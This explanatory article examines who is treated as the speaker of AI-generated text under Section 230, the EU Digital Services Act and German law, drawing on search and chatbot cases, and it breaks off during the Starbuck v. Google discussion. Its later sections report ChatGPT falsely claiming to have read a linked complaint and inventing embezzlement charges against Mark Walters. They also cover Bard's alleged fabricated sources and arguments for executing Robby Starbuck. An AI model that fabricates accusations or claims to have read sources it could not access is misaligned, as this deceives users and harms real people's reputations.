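# Retrieval, output filters and liability for generative AI: who is treated as the speaker

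## How a generated answer is built and how the law decides who is speaking

Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound on request. Most of those that produce text run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of writing to predict which word is likely to come next. Companies use these models in chatbots, search engines, advertising tools and social media accounts. Sometimes the output falsely accuses a real person, or includes advice or an image that harms someone, and the injured person looks for someone to sue. The possible defendants are the operator (the company that offers the system to the public, whether or not it also trained the model), the user who typed the request, and the people who wrote the material the system drew on.

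Lawmakers settled much of this a generation ago for companies that carry other people's words. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In the European Union, a hosting exemption, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, shields a service that stores users' information until it learns of something illegal and fails to act. Both protections cover only other people's words, and whether a generated answer counts as someone else's words is disputed. Courts therefore have to decide on attribution, meaning whose statement the output is in law, and to do so they have to look at how the system produced it.

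### One question through the system

Take an invented case. A user asks an AI search assistant whether the Alder Street Bakery failed a health inspection.

Before the user types anything, the operator has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request, such as to be brief, cite sources and answer directly. Users normally never see it. The user's question comes next, and its words are clearly the user's own. Those words affect more than the topic of the answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that changing a word in the prompt can change the output, and that entering the same prompt twice can produce two different answers.

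Next, in retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval for short), the system fetches documents and gives them to the model before it writes. For example, it might fetch two pages. One is a local newspaper article reporting that the Alder Street Bakery passed its March inspection after replacing a broken refrigerator. The other is a county notice closing a different bakery, on Alder Avenue, because of rodents. The words on those pages are the newspaper's and the county's, but the operator's software chose the two pages from everything it could have found. A chatbot without retrieval answers from model memory, the patterns that training left in the model.

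The model then generates the answer one word at a time. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024) contrasts this step with an ordinary search engine, which may just display an extract from a website. The model's answer reads, "County inspectors closed the Alder Street Bakery in March after finding rodents." Each element of that sentence comes from one of the two pages, but neither page contains the whole statement. It is therefore an unsupported statement, meaning one that appears in none of the retrieved or cited sources, and it is also false. No human wrote it. The people who wrote the training data contributed only in that the model learned from their text how sentences about inspections usually go.

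The system attaches a citation link, for example to the county notice. The page is the county's, but the implied assurance that it supports the sentence comes from the operator's system, and here that assurance is wrong. A careful reader can discover this by clicking the link, but a less careful one will trust the sentence as if it came from the county.

Before the answer appears, an output classifier may score it. This is a separate program that can block, replace or flag text or images. It adds almost no words except the stock message, written by the operator, that users see when it blocks something. In a refusal, by contrast, the model itself declines because of its training or instructions. A classifier that looks for violence or sexual content will let the bakery sentence through, because the sentence looks harmless and the classifier does not check whether it is true. Finally, the operator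 displays the answer on its own page, under its own name, perhaps above the ordinary search results and perhaps with a warning that AI can make mistakes.

The user's words enter at the prompt and third parties' words enter through training and retrieval, while the operator is involved in every stage. That involvement does not by itself make the operator the speaker, since a newspaper's printer is also involved in every page. But this mix of contributors explains why lawyers on both sides can describe the same system truthfully and reach opposite conclusions. The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place generative products on a spectrum between a retrieval search engine, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, and a "creative engine", which it is less likely to cover. The same product can fall at different points on that spectrum from one answer to the next.

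### Attribution, immunity and the rest of the claim

If the bakery sues, the court must decide who counts as the speaker of the sentence about rodents, whether a statute protects the operator, and whether the bakery has proved the other elements of its claim. People who debate AI liability in public tend to treat these as one question, as though a company that loses its immunity has also lost the case.

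In American defamation law, the plaintiff must generally prove a false statement of fact about the plaintiff that would damage its reputation; communication of the statement to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication even when it is private; fault by the defendant; and harm, which the law presumes for some kinds of accusation. A private plaintiff usually has to show at least negligence. A public official or public figure has to show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite.

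Even if a court attributes the rodent sentence to the operator and finds no immunity, a defamation claim can still fail. If only the bakery's owner saw the sentence, after typing the question herself, the claim fails because the sentence reached nobody else, even though it is false and damaging. If a thousand customers saw it but the owner is a well-known politician, she has to prove actual malice, and it is not obvious whose state of mind a court should examine when no employee of the operator knew the sentence existed.

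In *Bouck*, Meta lost its Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements, but it still won dismissal because federal securities law preempted the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

### Section 230 and the meaning of "development"

Congress passed Section 230 in reaction to a 1995 New York ruling, and this history matters for AI filters. Prodigy, an online service whose message boards took in over 60,000 postings a day, had deleted some offensive messages. The court concluded that this made Prodigy a publisher, liable for the defamatory messages it failed to delete. In an earlier case, a competitor that reviewed nothing had escaped liability. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later described this as a grim choice between taking responsibility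 for every message and deleting none (*Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, 2008). Section 230 allowed a service to screen other people's posts without becoming liable for the ones it missed.

Under subsection (c)(1) of U.S. Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider." Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for "the creation or development of information." Two parties can therefore both be content providers for the same sentence, and a service that is one of them cannot claim the protection for that sentence. The statute does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it is not a defense to a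 copyright claim.

One of the definitions looks helpful to AI operators at first sight. The services that the statute covers include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which is not a bad description of a system that summarises web pages. An operator can use this to show that it runs the right kind of service. It does not follow that the digest is someone else's information. The definition identifies who may invoke the protection, and the remaining conditions still apply. Ryan lists them as courts usually state them:

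1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information.
3. Another information content provider created that information.

The defendant must show all three elements of Section 230 immunity, according to a Massachusetts ruling summarised in Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. A chatbot or an AI search engine can probably show the first easily, that it is an interactive computer service, and Ryan thinks many generative systems meet this element. A defamation claim nearly always meets the second, that the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, because publication is part of the claim. A claim that a product's design is dangerous may not. The dispute is over the third element, whether someone else provided the information.

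*Roommates.com* supplies the test that many courts use for it. Roommate ran a website, with about 150,000 active listings, that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. Before subscribers could search or post, they had to use drop-down menus written by Roommate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, along with their preferences in a roommate on the same points. The site also had a blank box headed "Additional Comments" where subscribers could write whatever they liked about themselves and the roommate they wanted. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that all this amounted to illegal housing discrimination.

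An eleven-judge panel held that Roommate had no immunity for the required questions or the profiles built from the answers. Roommate had written the questions, limited the possible answers and made answering a condition of using the service, so it had helped to develop whatever discrimination the answers expressed. It also had no immunity for its search and email systems, which used those answers to hide listings from people. Roommate was immune for the comment box, although some of the comments were far cruder than anything in the menus. One subscriber wrote that he was "NOT looking for black muslims". Roommate published such comments as written, gave no guidance on their content and could not find the unlawful ones without reading every comment.

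Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, read "development" to mean "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness," which is called the material contribution test. Merely adding to content or arranging it does not count. He gave the example of an editor handling a user's message that a named person "did not steal the artwork." An editor who corrects the spelling or trims for length keeps the immunity, provided the edits are unrelated to the illegality, but one who deletes the word "not" loses it.

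Three judges dissented in part. Judge McKeown objected that drop-down menus and search filters are ordinary web tools, that the users had supplied all the answers, and that the majority had let the question of whether Roommate broke housing law influence its separate decision on immunity. The last objection has some merit, because a court cannot decide whether a service contributed to the *unlawfulness* of content without some idea of what would make the content unlawful. The majority nonetheless left the housing claims open. In 2012, on a second appeal, the court held that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to a person's choice of roommate, so Roommate won the case despite having lost its immunity.

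The bakery sentence is comparable to the example of the editor who deletes "not". The newspaper reported a passed inspection, but the answer reported a closure, so the defamatory meaning arose entirely inside the operator's system. Under the material contribution test, the operator's position looks worse than Roommate's, because Roommate's subscribers at least chose their answers, while no newspaper, county official or user made the false claim about the bakery.

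The operators' best reply is that the system is a neutral tool. The *Roommates.com* majority said that an ordinary search engine contributes nothing to the illegality when someone searches for a "white roommate", because it treats that query like any other. A language model also runs the same process for every request, and the Congressional Research Service reports a commentator's view that ChatGPT is "entirely driven by third-party input", namely its training data and the user's prompt. The argument has some force when an answer faithfully repeats a source's mistake, but much less when the statement is unsupported. The tools in the older cases were neutral between *other people's* messages, and a person had always composed the defamatory one. The fact that the user asked for the answer doesn't help the operators much either. Roommate had argued that its subscribers took the last step before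 publication, and Kozinski answered that a projectionist who presses the last button does not become the sole producer of the film.

An operator can also be liable for material it gathers from others. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, which the Congressional Research Service offers as a possible analogy, a website sold confidential telephone records that it had paid researchers to obtain. A federal appeals court held the operator responsible for developing the information, even though every record came from elsewhere. The analogy is loose for a system that fetches public web pages and garbles them, because Accusearch knowingly solicited information that the law forbade it to disclose.

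### What the protection is worth in a lawsuit

In August 2026, the immunity that lawyers usually attribute to Section 230 proved weaker than many of them had assumed. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in adolescents. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others go forward. Meta appealed immediately, before any trial.

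Federal courts normally hear one appeal, at the end of the case. The collateral order doctrine allows an immediate appeal from a few kinds of ruling, and one requirement is that an appeal after judgment would come too late to protect the right in question. Whether a defendant can appeal immediately therefore depends on whether the law gives immunity from suit or only a defence to liability. Immunity from suit is a right not to go through a trial, so it is lost once the trial has happened. A defence to liability protects the defendant only from losing, so an appeals court can still enforce it after the trial by reversing the judgment.

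The three-judge panel held that Section 230 provides only a defence. Meta relied on subsection (e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought" that conflicts with the statute. Judge Nguyen, writing for the panel, read this as a rule about which state laws survive, and pointed to other statutes in which Congress had expressly granted "immunity from suit". She conceded that the court had used that phrase loosely about Section 230 in the past, but it had never had to decide the point. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the point directly, reached the same result in 2016. The panel also found the doctrine's other two requirements unmet, because the trial judge had left the Section 230 issue open and deciding it meant examining the content and context of the plaintiffs' allegations. It dismissed the appeals. The trial was due to start that week, according to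 the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

Defenders of Section 230 reacted angrily. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the statute was useful in practice because it got weak cases thrown out early, before legal costs could frighten a website into deleting lawful speech. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes the same point for small services without Meta's budget. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group she writes for, draws a comparison with government officials, who can appeal immediately when a judge denies them qualified immunity. Kozinski's opinion in *Roommates.com* also supports the critics. He wrote that in close cases courts must protect websites "from having to fight costly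 and protracted legal battles", and not only from losing them.

The panel has the stronger argument on the text. Kozinski was telling judges which side to favor when there is little evidence of a website's involvement, and the timing of appeals was not before him. The critics also overstate the loss somewhat. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, and a defendant can still ask for permission to appeal early, as Meta had done unsuccessfully over an earlier group of claims. But defendants, at least in the western states, have lost the *right* to have a second court review a refusal to dismiss before trial. Without that permission, a defendant whose case should have been dismissed must now go through the whole lawsuit or pay to settle.

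This will probably affect AI operators more than social networks. When a user posts a libel, a judge can often see from the complaint alone who wrote it. To tell whether a generated sentence came from a retrieved page or from the model, the judge may need to see the system prompt, the pages fetched and the classifier's settings. A judge who wants that evidence before ruling will let the case proceed, and the operator will have to hand over documents it would much rather keep private.

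### The European exemption and the German hinge

European law starts from a similar idea but attaches more conditions. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced with its recitals by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, covers information that a service stores at the request of the user who provided it. The service is not liable if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or if it acts quickly to remove the content or disable access to it once it knows. For damages claims, the service also loses the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent and did not act. Section 230(c)(1) has no such knowledge condition. A court may still order a service that meets every condition in Article 6 to stop an infringement.

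Recital 18 bears most directly on AI. It withholds the exemption from a provider that goes beyond neutral, technical and automatic processing and takes "an active role" giving it knowledge of the information or control over it (Council of the EU, 2022). It also rules out the exemption for information that comes from the provider itself. An operator defending the bakery sentence would have to argue that the user provided it, although the user provided only a question. Filtering does not forfeit the exemption under recital 26 if the service looks for illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. Congress adopted a similar protection in response to the Prodigy ruling.

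The exemption only defines when a provider is *not* liable. Otherwise, liability for defamation depends on national law, and German courts distinguish two kinds of infringer. A direct infringer (*unmittelbarer Störer*) causes the violation by its own conduct, and a court can order it to stop without finding it at fault. An indirect infringer only contributes to someone else's violation, typically by hosting it, and is liable only if it has breached a reasonable duty to check. In a 2016 case about the doctor-rating site Jameda, which Schulenburg and Eibl summarise for the medical association of North Rhine, the Federal Court of Justice held that a patient's review was not the site's own assertion and treated the duty to check as the question to decide. In practice, that duty starts with a complaint. The site must look into it and, according to Springer Medizin's *No Carte Blanche* (2017),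 if necessary ask the reviewer to prove that they were a patient.

A company moves from the indirect category to the direct one when it adopts someone else's statement (*Zu-eigen-Machen*, literally "making one's own"). *Störerhaftung des Betreibers eines Bewertungsportals* (2017), a decision of the same Federal Court of Justice (BGH), shows that minor edits can be enough. In 2014, a man who had developed sepsis after an operation on his nasal septum posted a harsh review of the private clinic on a hospital-rating site, and the clinic's lawyers demanded its removal. As a compromise, the site's operator edited the review without consulting the patient. He inserted a few words attributing the complication to the patient's "particular constitution", struck out a remark that police had seized files, and wrote to the clinic that no further changes seemed necessary. The court held that he had made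 the review his own and upheld an order against him.

Under the court's definition, a service adopts third-party content when it visibly takes responsibility for the substance, judged objectively and on all the circumstances. The court urged restraint in finding adoption and held that the absence of a disclaimer alone would not have been enough. It found adoption because the operator had checked the content and decided by himself which statements to change, cut or keep. Ordinary readers of the site could not have known this, but he had told the clinic, which made his responsibility visible enough in relation to the clinic. The court still weighed his freedom of expression against the clinic's reputation, and ruled against him because the statements were untrue or rested on untrue facts.

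An AI summary can be classified in two ways under this scheme, and courts in Munich and Berlin have since ruled on such summaries. If the summary passes on what other people wrote and the operator has not adopted their statements, the operator is only an indirect infringer, and the bakery has to complain first and wait to see whether the operator reacts. If the sentence about rodents is the operator's own from the start, the operator is a direct infringer, and the bakery can ask for an injunction on the day the sentence appears.

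## Search snippets and autocomplete: automated text before chatbots

Search engines and review sites published machine-made text long before chatbots existed. A search engine copies a few words from a web page and prints them under the link as a snippet. It also suggests the rest of a query as the user types (autocomplete) and turns addresses into pins on a map. Some of this output was false and harmed people, and courts in the United States and Germany had to decide whether it still counted as content from whoever had supplied the source material. Lawyers on both sides of AI cases now rely on those decisions.

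### Snippets, stars and map pins in American courts

Colin O'Kroley googled himself and found an entry in which an ellipsis joined two fragments, "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N" and "Colin O'Kroley v Pringle." He had never been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The entry came from the Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarises Texas court opinions and had listed *O'Kroley v. Pringle* immediately after such a case. Neither fragment was false, since the first described the earlier case and the second was the name of his own. Anyone who clicked the link would have seen that the cases were unrelated, but on Google's page only an ellipsis separated them, and a hurried reader would take the line as a description of one case.

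O'Kroley, who had no lawyer, sued Google and several others for $19.2 trillion, with claims ranging from libel to cruel and unusual punishment. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 barred his claims against Google and upheld their dismissal. Google's software had removed spaces and altered the font, which the court called "automated editorial acts", and Google had left the result up after O'Kroley complained. The court treated all of this as part of a publisher's ordinary role of deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter what other people have written.

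O'Kroley's one good argument was that the ellipsis tied him to the crime, so Google was responsible for what made the text defamatory. The court answered that Google had not added the ellipsis, which was already in the Texas Advance Sheet's preview of the case.

This makes the decision less useful to AI operators than its outcome suggests. If Google's software had joined the text, the court would have faced a harder question under the material contribution test. Under *Roommates.com*, an editor may trim a message for length only if the trimming is unrelated to the illegality, and here the trimming would have produced the illegality. Google could still have argued its case, because the court also repeated an earlier holding that "develop" does not cover the functions of an ordinary search engine. But the judges did not have to decide whether that argument would have succeeded.

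Less than two months later, the Ninth Circuit's *Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc.* (2016) dealt with a number that software had computed. Douglas Kimzey, a locksmith near Seattle, objected to a one-star Yelp review in which a user called Sarah K wrote that a $50 quote had become charges of $35 for the visit and $175 for the lock. A suit against Yelp for hosting the review would have failed under Section 230, so Kimzey, who also had no lawyer, argued that Yelp had made the review its own content by designing the stars and promoting the review on Google.

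Judge McKeown, who had dissented in part in *Roommates.com*, called this theory "creation by transformation". She granted it "superficial appeal", but she thought it would make the immunity meaningless because the same allegation could easily be made about any publisher. Yelp's system reduced users' ratings to "a single, aggregate metric", which the court considered user-generated data. The stars did not make the reviewer's words any more defamatory, and the court doubted that a one-star rating could be defamatory at all.

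An average rating can be a figure that no reviewer gave. If one customer gives one star and another gives four, the average is two and a half. It is still reasonable to attribute that figure to the reviewers, because their ratings determine it.

Map pins follow less strictly from their inputs. In the D.C. Circuit's *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019), fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over "scam" competitors, which allegedly ran hundreds or thousands of websites posing as local businesses. The competitors allegedly gave fictitious addresses or none, and used call centres to obtain local phone numbers. The search engines turned such details into pins, so a user might see a nearby locksmith who did not exist. The plaintiffs alleged that the search engines did this deliberately, to make honest locksmiths pay for advertisements.

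Chief Judge Garland began with the easiest example, a phone that sends its location to a search engine, which then displays the user as a pin on a map. The locksmiths' lawyer conceded that Section 230 covers that. Garland saw no difference when the engine converts a scammer's exact street address into a pin, because it is again showing someone else's data in another format. The difficult example was a website that said only that the business served the Washington metropolitan area and gave a phone number with Washington's 202 area code. According to the locksmiths, the software then placed a pin "arbitrarily" somewhere in that area, so the map showed a particular spot although the scammer had named only a region.

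The court held that Section 230 protected these pins too, for two reasons. First, the scammer's information limited where the pin could go, and the added precision came only from showing every result on a map. Second, the algorithm treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike, which the plaintiffs had practically admitted by alleging that the scammers "tricked Google".

Garland limited the holding. He wrote in a footnote that the court was not protecting all information derived from third parties, and that these pins "hew to" the information behind them. At oral argument the defendants had suggested that they would be immune even if they made up locksmiths' addresses. Garland called this "remarkable" and rejected it, because a fabricated address is not information provided by someone else. An arbitrarily placed pin is similar to a fabricated address, and the difference seems to be whether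 the result stays within what the third party said. On that reasoning, Section 230 would not protect a pin in Chicago for a locksmith who claimed to serve only Washington.

Under all three cases, a service does not become the author of other people's information by transforming it with a neutral method. Operators of AI systems emphasise the word "neutral". But the court in *Marshall's Locksmith* relied on both neutrality and the pins' closeness to their source, and it did not say that neutrality alone would have been enough. The invented answer about the Alder Street Bakery also came from a neutral process, but it did not stay close to its sources.

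The three decisions also provide weaker support than their number suggests. Two of the plaintiffs had no lawyer, and all three cases ended on motions to dismiss, before anyone examined how the software worked. The plaintiffs in *Marshall's Locksmith* made two stronger accusations: that the search engines altered results by hand to increase profits, and that they moved the same scammer's pin to be near whoever was searching. The court considered neither because the plaintiffs had dropped the first on appeal and left the second out of their complaint.

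### Germany: the search engine's own words, but a duty only after notice

In *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?*, Goldman commented on the trial court's ruling for Google. He used O'Kroley's snippet as an example of the growing gap between American and European search results, and he preferred the American rule. German courts had already taken a different approach to autocomplete.

R.S., identified only by his initials in the German judgment, founded a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing. In May 2010 he typed his name into Google, and autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He and the company sued, saying that he had no connection with either and that no search result showed any. The courts in Cologne rejected the claim. They reasoned that an average user takes a suggestion to mean only that other people have typed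 these words together or that the words appear on linked pages, and that this was true.

In *Google Autocomplete* (2013), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reversed. It held that users expect the suggested words to have something to do with the name they typed, or at least think it possible, because Google designs the feature to be useful and ranks suggestions by how often people have entered them. The suggestions therefore amounted to a statement that R.S. was factually connected to Scientology or fraud. The court attributed that statement directly to Google because Google's program, not a third party, had linked the terms after analysing what users typed. The suggestions were Google's "own" content, so the German hosting exemption of the time did not apply.

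Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 2016) sided with the German courts and held that a search engine is responsible for an algorithm it has developed itself. An American court following *Kimzey* would probably reach the opposite conclusion about the same software, because it aggregates what users have typed by a method that treats every name alike.

An injunction against a direct infringer requires no fault, but the court still asked what Google had done wrong, even though it had called the suggestions Google's own. It found nothing wrong with developing or using the software, which was a lawful business, and harmful combinations arose only when users typed them. Google could be blamed only for failing to take enough precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. A preventive filter might be necessary and workable for material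 such as child pornography, but no filter could catch every attack on a person's reputation. Google's duty to check therefore began when it learned of a violation, and it then had to prevent a repetition. The court sent the case back to Cologne to apply this rule.

Both sides in a German lawsuit over an AI answer can cite this ruling. It treats machine-generated word combinations as the operator's own content, but requires a complaint before the operator is liable.

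The BGH (2018) treated ordinary search results more leniently. A couple wanted Google to stop listing pages that insulted them, install a filter against certain word combinations and pay compensation. The court held that the pages were not Google's own content, because other people had put them online, and that Google had not adopted them by indexing them automatically. That left indirect liability, for which the court asked less of a search engine than of a review site. A review site can ask the reviewer to respond to a complaint, but a search engine usually has no legal relationship with the people whose pages it lists, so it would tend to delete links whenever in doubt if it feared liability. Each deletion would hide a whole page, not just the offending passage.

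Google therefore had to act only after specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first glance. The insults, though abusive, did not qualify because they were part of a dispute about the couple's conduct in connection with an internet forum. The court also refused to require the filter. According to *German appeals court says Google doesn't have to check links* (2018), Presiding Judge Gregor Galke explained that making Google check every link would paralyse the service.

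The court's examples of obvious violations included cases of clearly mistaken identity. O'Kroley's snippet, which connected him with a stranger's case, looks a lot like one. His complaint to Google might have got the entry removed in Germany, but it made no difference in the United States, because Section 230 protects a service even if it knows that the content is false. European data protection law has since given people another route. Under the CJEU's *Recht auf Löschung* (2022), a search engine must delist a page if the person concerned proves that its information is obviously incorrect, and they do not need a court judgment against the website first.

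### What a snippet cannot do

These older tools could express only a narrow range of things. A star rating is a number on a short scale, a map pin marks a place, and an autocomplete suggestion is a few words with no verb to show how they are related. A snippet comes closest to ordinary language, but it copies its words from the page.

A language model can compose new sentences, so given the page that O'Kroley found, it might write, "Colin O'Kroley was charged with indecency with a child in Texas." The snippet placed two fragments side by side and left readers to draw that conclusion. The model's sentence states it explicitly and omits the ellipsis, which was the only sign that something was missing. Readers also have less reason to check a complete sentence than a pair of fragments. The law firm Grünecker notes in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that AI search summaries combine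 several sources and present the result as a direct answer. A user may therefore never look at the source pages.

The older cases are still relevant. If an answer accurately paraphrases a page that is wrong, the operator has done little more than Google did with a scammer's address, and the comparison with *Marshall's Locksmith* is fair. If no retrieved page supports the answer, the operator is closer to the defendant who makes up addresses. Scholars disagree about how far the American cases extend to retrieval, but a judge can at least apply the test in *Marshall's Locksmith* by comparing the answer with the pages the system retrieved.

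German operators will find it hard to rely on the lenient parts of the two rulings. The court excused Google's autocomplete partly because harmful combinations arose only from what users had typed, but a model can produce a false accusation that nobody has typed. It excused Google's search results partly because deleting a link hides someone else's whole page, but an operator can correct or withhold one generated sentence without hiding any source. The Munich court refused in 2026 to treat Google's AI summaries like search results, partly because the summaries contained claims found in no source, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

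The comparison is weaker still without retrieval. A chatbot that answers from model memory has fetched no page, so its answer has no equivalent of the Texas Advance Sheet text that was shortened with an ellipsis, or of the scammer's website that limited the map pin to Washington.

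## Chatbots answering without sources: Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

Judges in two American states have ruled in defamation cases about chatbot answers that were not based on a source page. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host. In July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim against Google. The parties argued about how readers would understand the output, what the company knew and whether the plaintiff had suffered any harm. Neither ruling involved Section 230.

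### The lawsuit that ChatGPT made up

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued Washington State's attorney general over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights site AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what Riehl did next from the chat logs and his deposition.

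Riehl began by pasting passages of the complaint into ChatGPT and asking for a summary, which was accurate. Then he opened a new conversation and supplied only the link. One second later ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and "cannot read or retrieve any documents". That was true of the version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also had little information about events after 2021. Riehl sent the link again with no other words. This time ChatGPT replied with an apology, a claim to have reviewed the document, and a description of a suit accusing SAF's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. Riehl typed "can you read this" and sent the link a third time. ChatGPT replied that it could and identified the accused officer as Mark Walters.

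Walters was a friend of Riehl's and had never held either post. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about him, ChatGPT produced one in convincing legal prose, which Reason reprints. It accused Walters of breaching his "fiduciary duty of loyalty and care" by taking SAF's money and manipulating its bank statements to hide the theft. Riehl then asked for the whole complaint, and ChatGPT invented one, called *Gottlieb v. Walters* after SAF's founder Alan Gottlieb, with a case number that belonged to an unrelated suit.

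The same model had handled the same lawsuit correctly a little earlier, when the prompt included text from the complaint. In the second conversation it had only a web address containing the letters "saf" and the word "Complaint", and it generated the sort of complaint that might involve a group with those initials.

Riehl searched for news of the embezzlement, found none, and telephoned Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl knew it was false within about an hour and a half and never published it. The next day he and Walters both retyped the original prompts word for word and could not get ChatGPT to repeat the accusation.

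### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute over the facts. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no damages to recover.

Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the judge asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge had a cutoff date. OpenAI's terms of use warned of incorrect output, and a line under the text box warned of "inaccurate information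 about people, places, or facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he had the real complaint.

This is the least convincing part of the judgment. Monroe (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued for Walters that Riehl had believed the accusation might be true. Riehl testified that the text was "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He had also discounted ChatGPT's message about internet access because its later replies indicated that it could read the link. OpenAI's brief quotes other passages, in which Riehl said he knew at once that something was wrong. A judge deciding summary judgment is supposed to view conflicting evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial.

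The judge wrote that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it", in a passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. But people usually verify an accusation because they think it could be true. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a reader pick out the false one. Goldman observes that if such warnings were enough by themselves, suing over AI defamation would be pointless. The ruling can be read more narrowly, because Riehl was much better placed to spot the error than a stranger who had never seen the SAF complaint and did not know Walters.

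To decide negligence, the court asked what a reasonable publisher with OpenAI's skill and experience would have done, and Walters offered no evidence on this. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that every major language model makes such errors, that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce them, and that nobody could feasibly check each answer before it appeared. Walters replied that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, since OpenAI knew that it made things up. The judge rejected this because it would make an operator liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability. That seems right, but a plaintiff who brings an expert and identifies a particular precaution the operator failed to take could still have a good case. Goldman also objects to relying on industry practice, because a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which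 courts will judge it.

The judge also held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, at least for this purpose, so he had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Monroe objected that ChatGPT had invented the only controversy at issue. He also argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it knew ChatGPT could be wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Monroe compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…".

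The judge drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations* quotes her as writing that they "negate any possibility" of a finding of actual malice. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that her reasoning rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. But it goes too far as a general rule, because a newspaper that knowingly printed a lie could not escape liability by noting on its front page that some stories may be wrong. Walters's real difficulty was that nobody at OpenAI had known about this output before he sued, and knowing that a system sometimes errs is different from knowing that a particular sentence is probably false.

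Damages were the easiest ground to decide. Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" the lawsuit brought him. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first, and he had not done so. Monroe argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could hardly retract a private chat.

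OpenAI did not argue Section 230 in its summary-judgment brief, which cites only three Georgia statutory provisions, on procedure and damages. A Section 230 defence would have required another information content provider to have supplied the embezzlement story, and none had. Riehl had asked about a different lawsuit, and the real complaint did not mention Walters. OpenAI did contest attribution by arguing, in its last footnote, that erroneous software output is not a "publication" under Georgia law, and according to Monroe it maintained during the case that it had made no statements at all. None of the three grounds for summary judgment depends on these arguments, so *Walters* is weak authority on who the speaker was.

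### What Google's models wrote about Robby Starbuck

Starbuck is a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee. His *Complaint, Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) involves three Google products and covers almost two years. The details below are his allegations.

In December 2023, Starbuck found that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. When he asked for sources, Bard listed articles, videos and books that did not exist. It also wrote arguments for executing him. Starbuck says that Bard refused a similar request about the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and he takes the difference as a sign of political bias. This is weak evidence, because refusals vary with wording and context, and a single comparison cannot distinguish a biased design from an erratic one.

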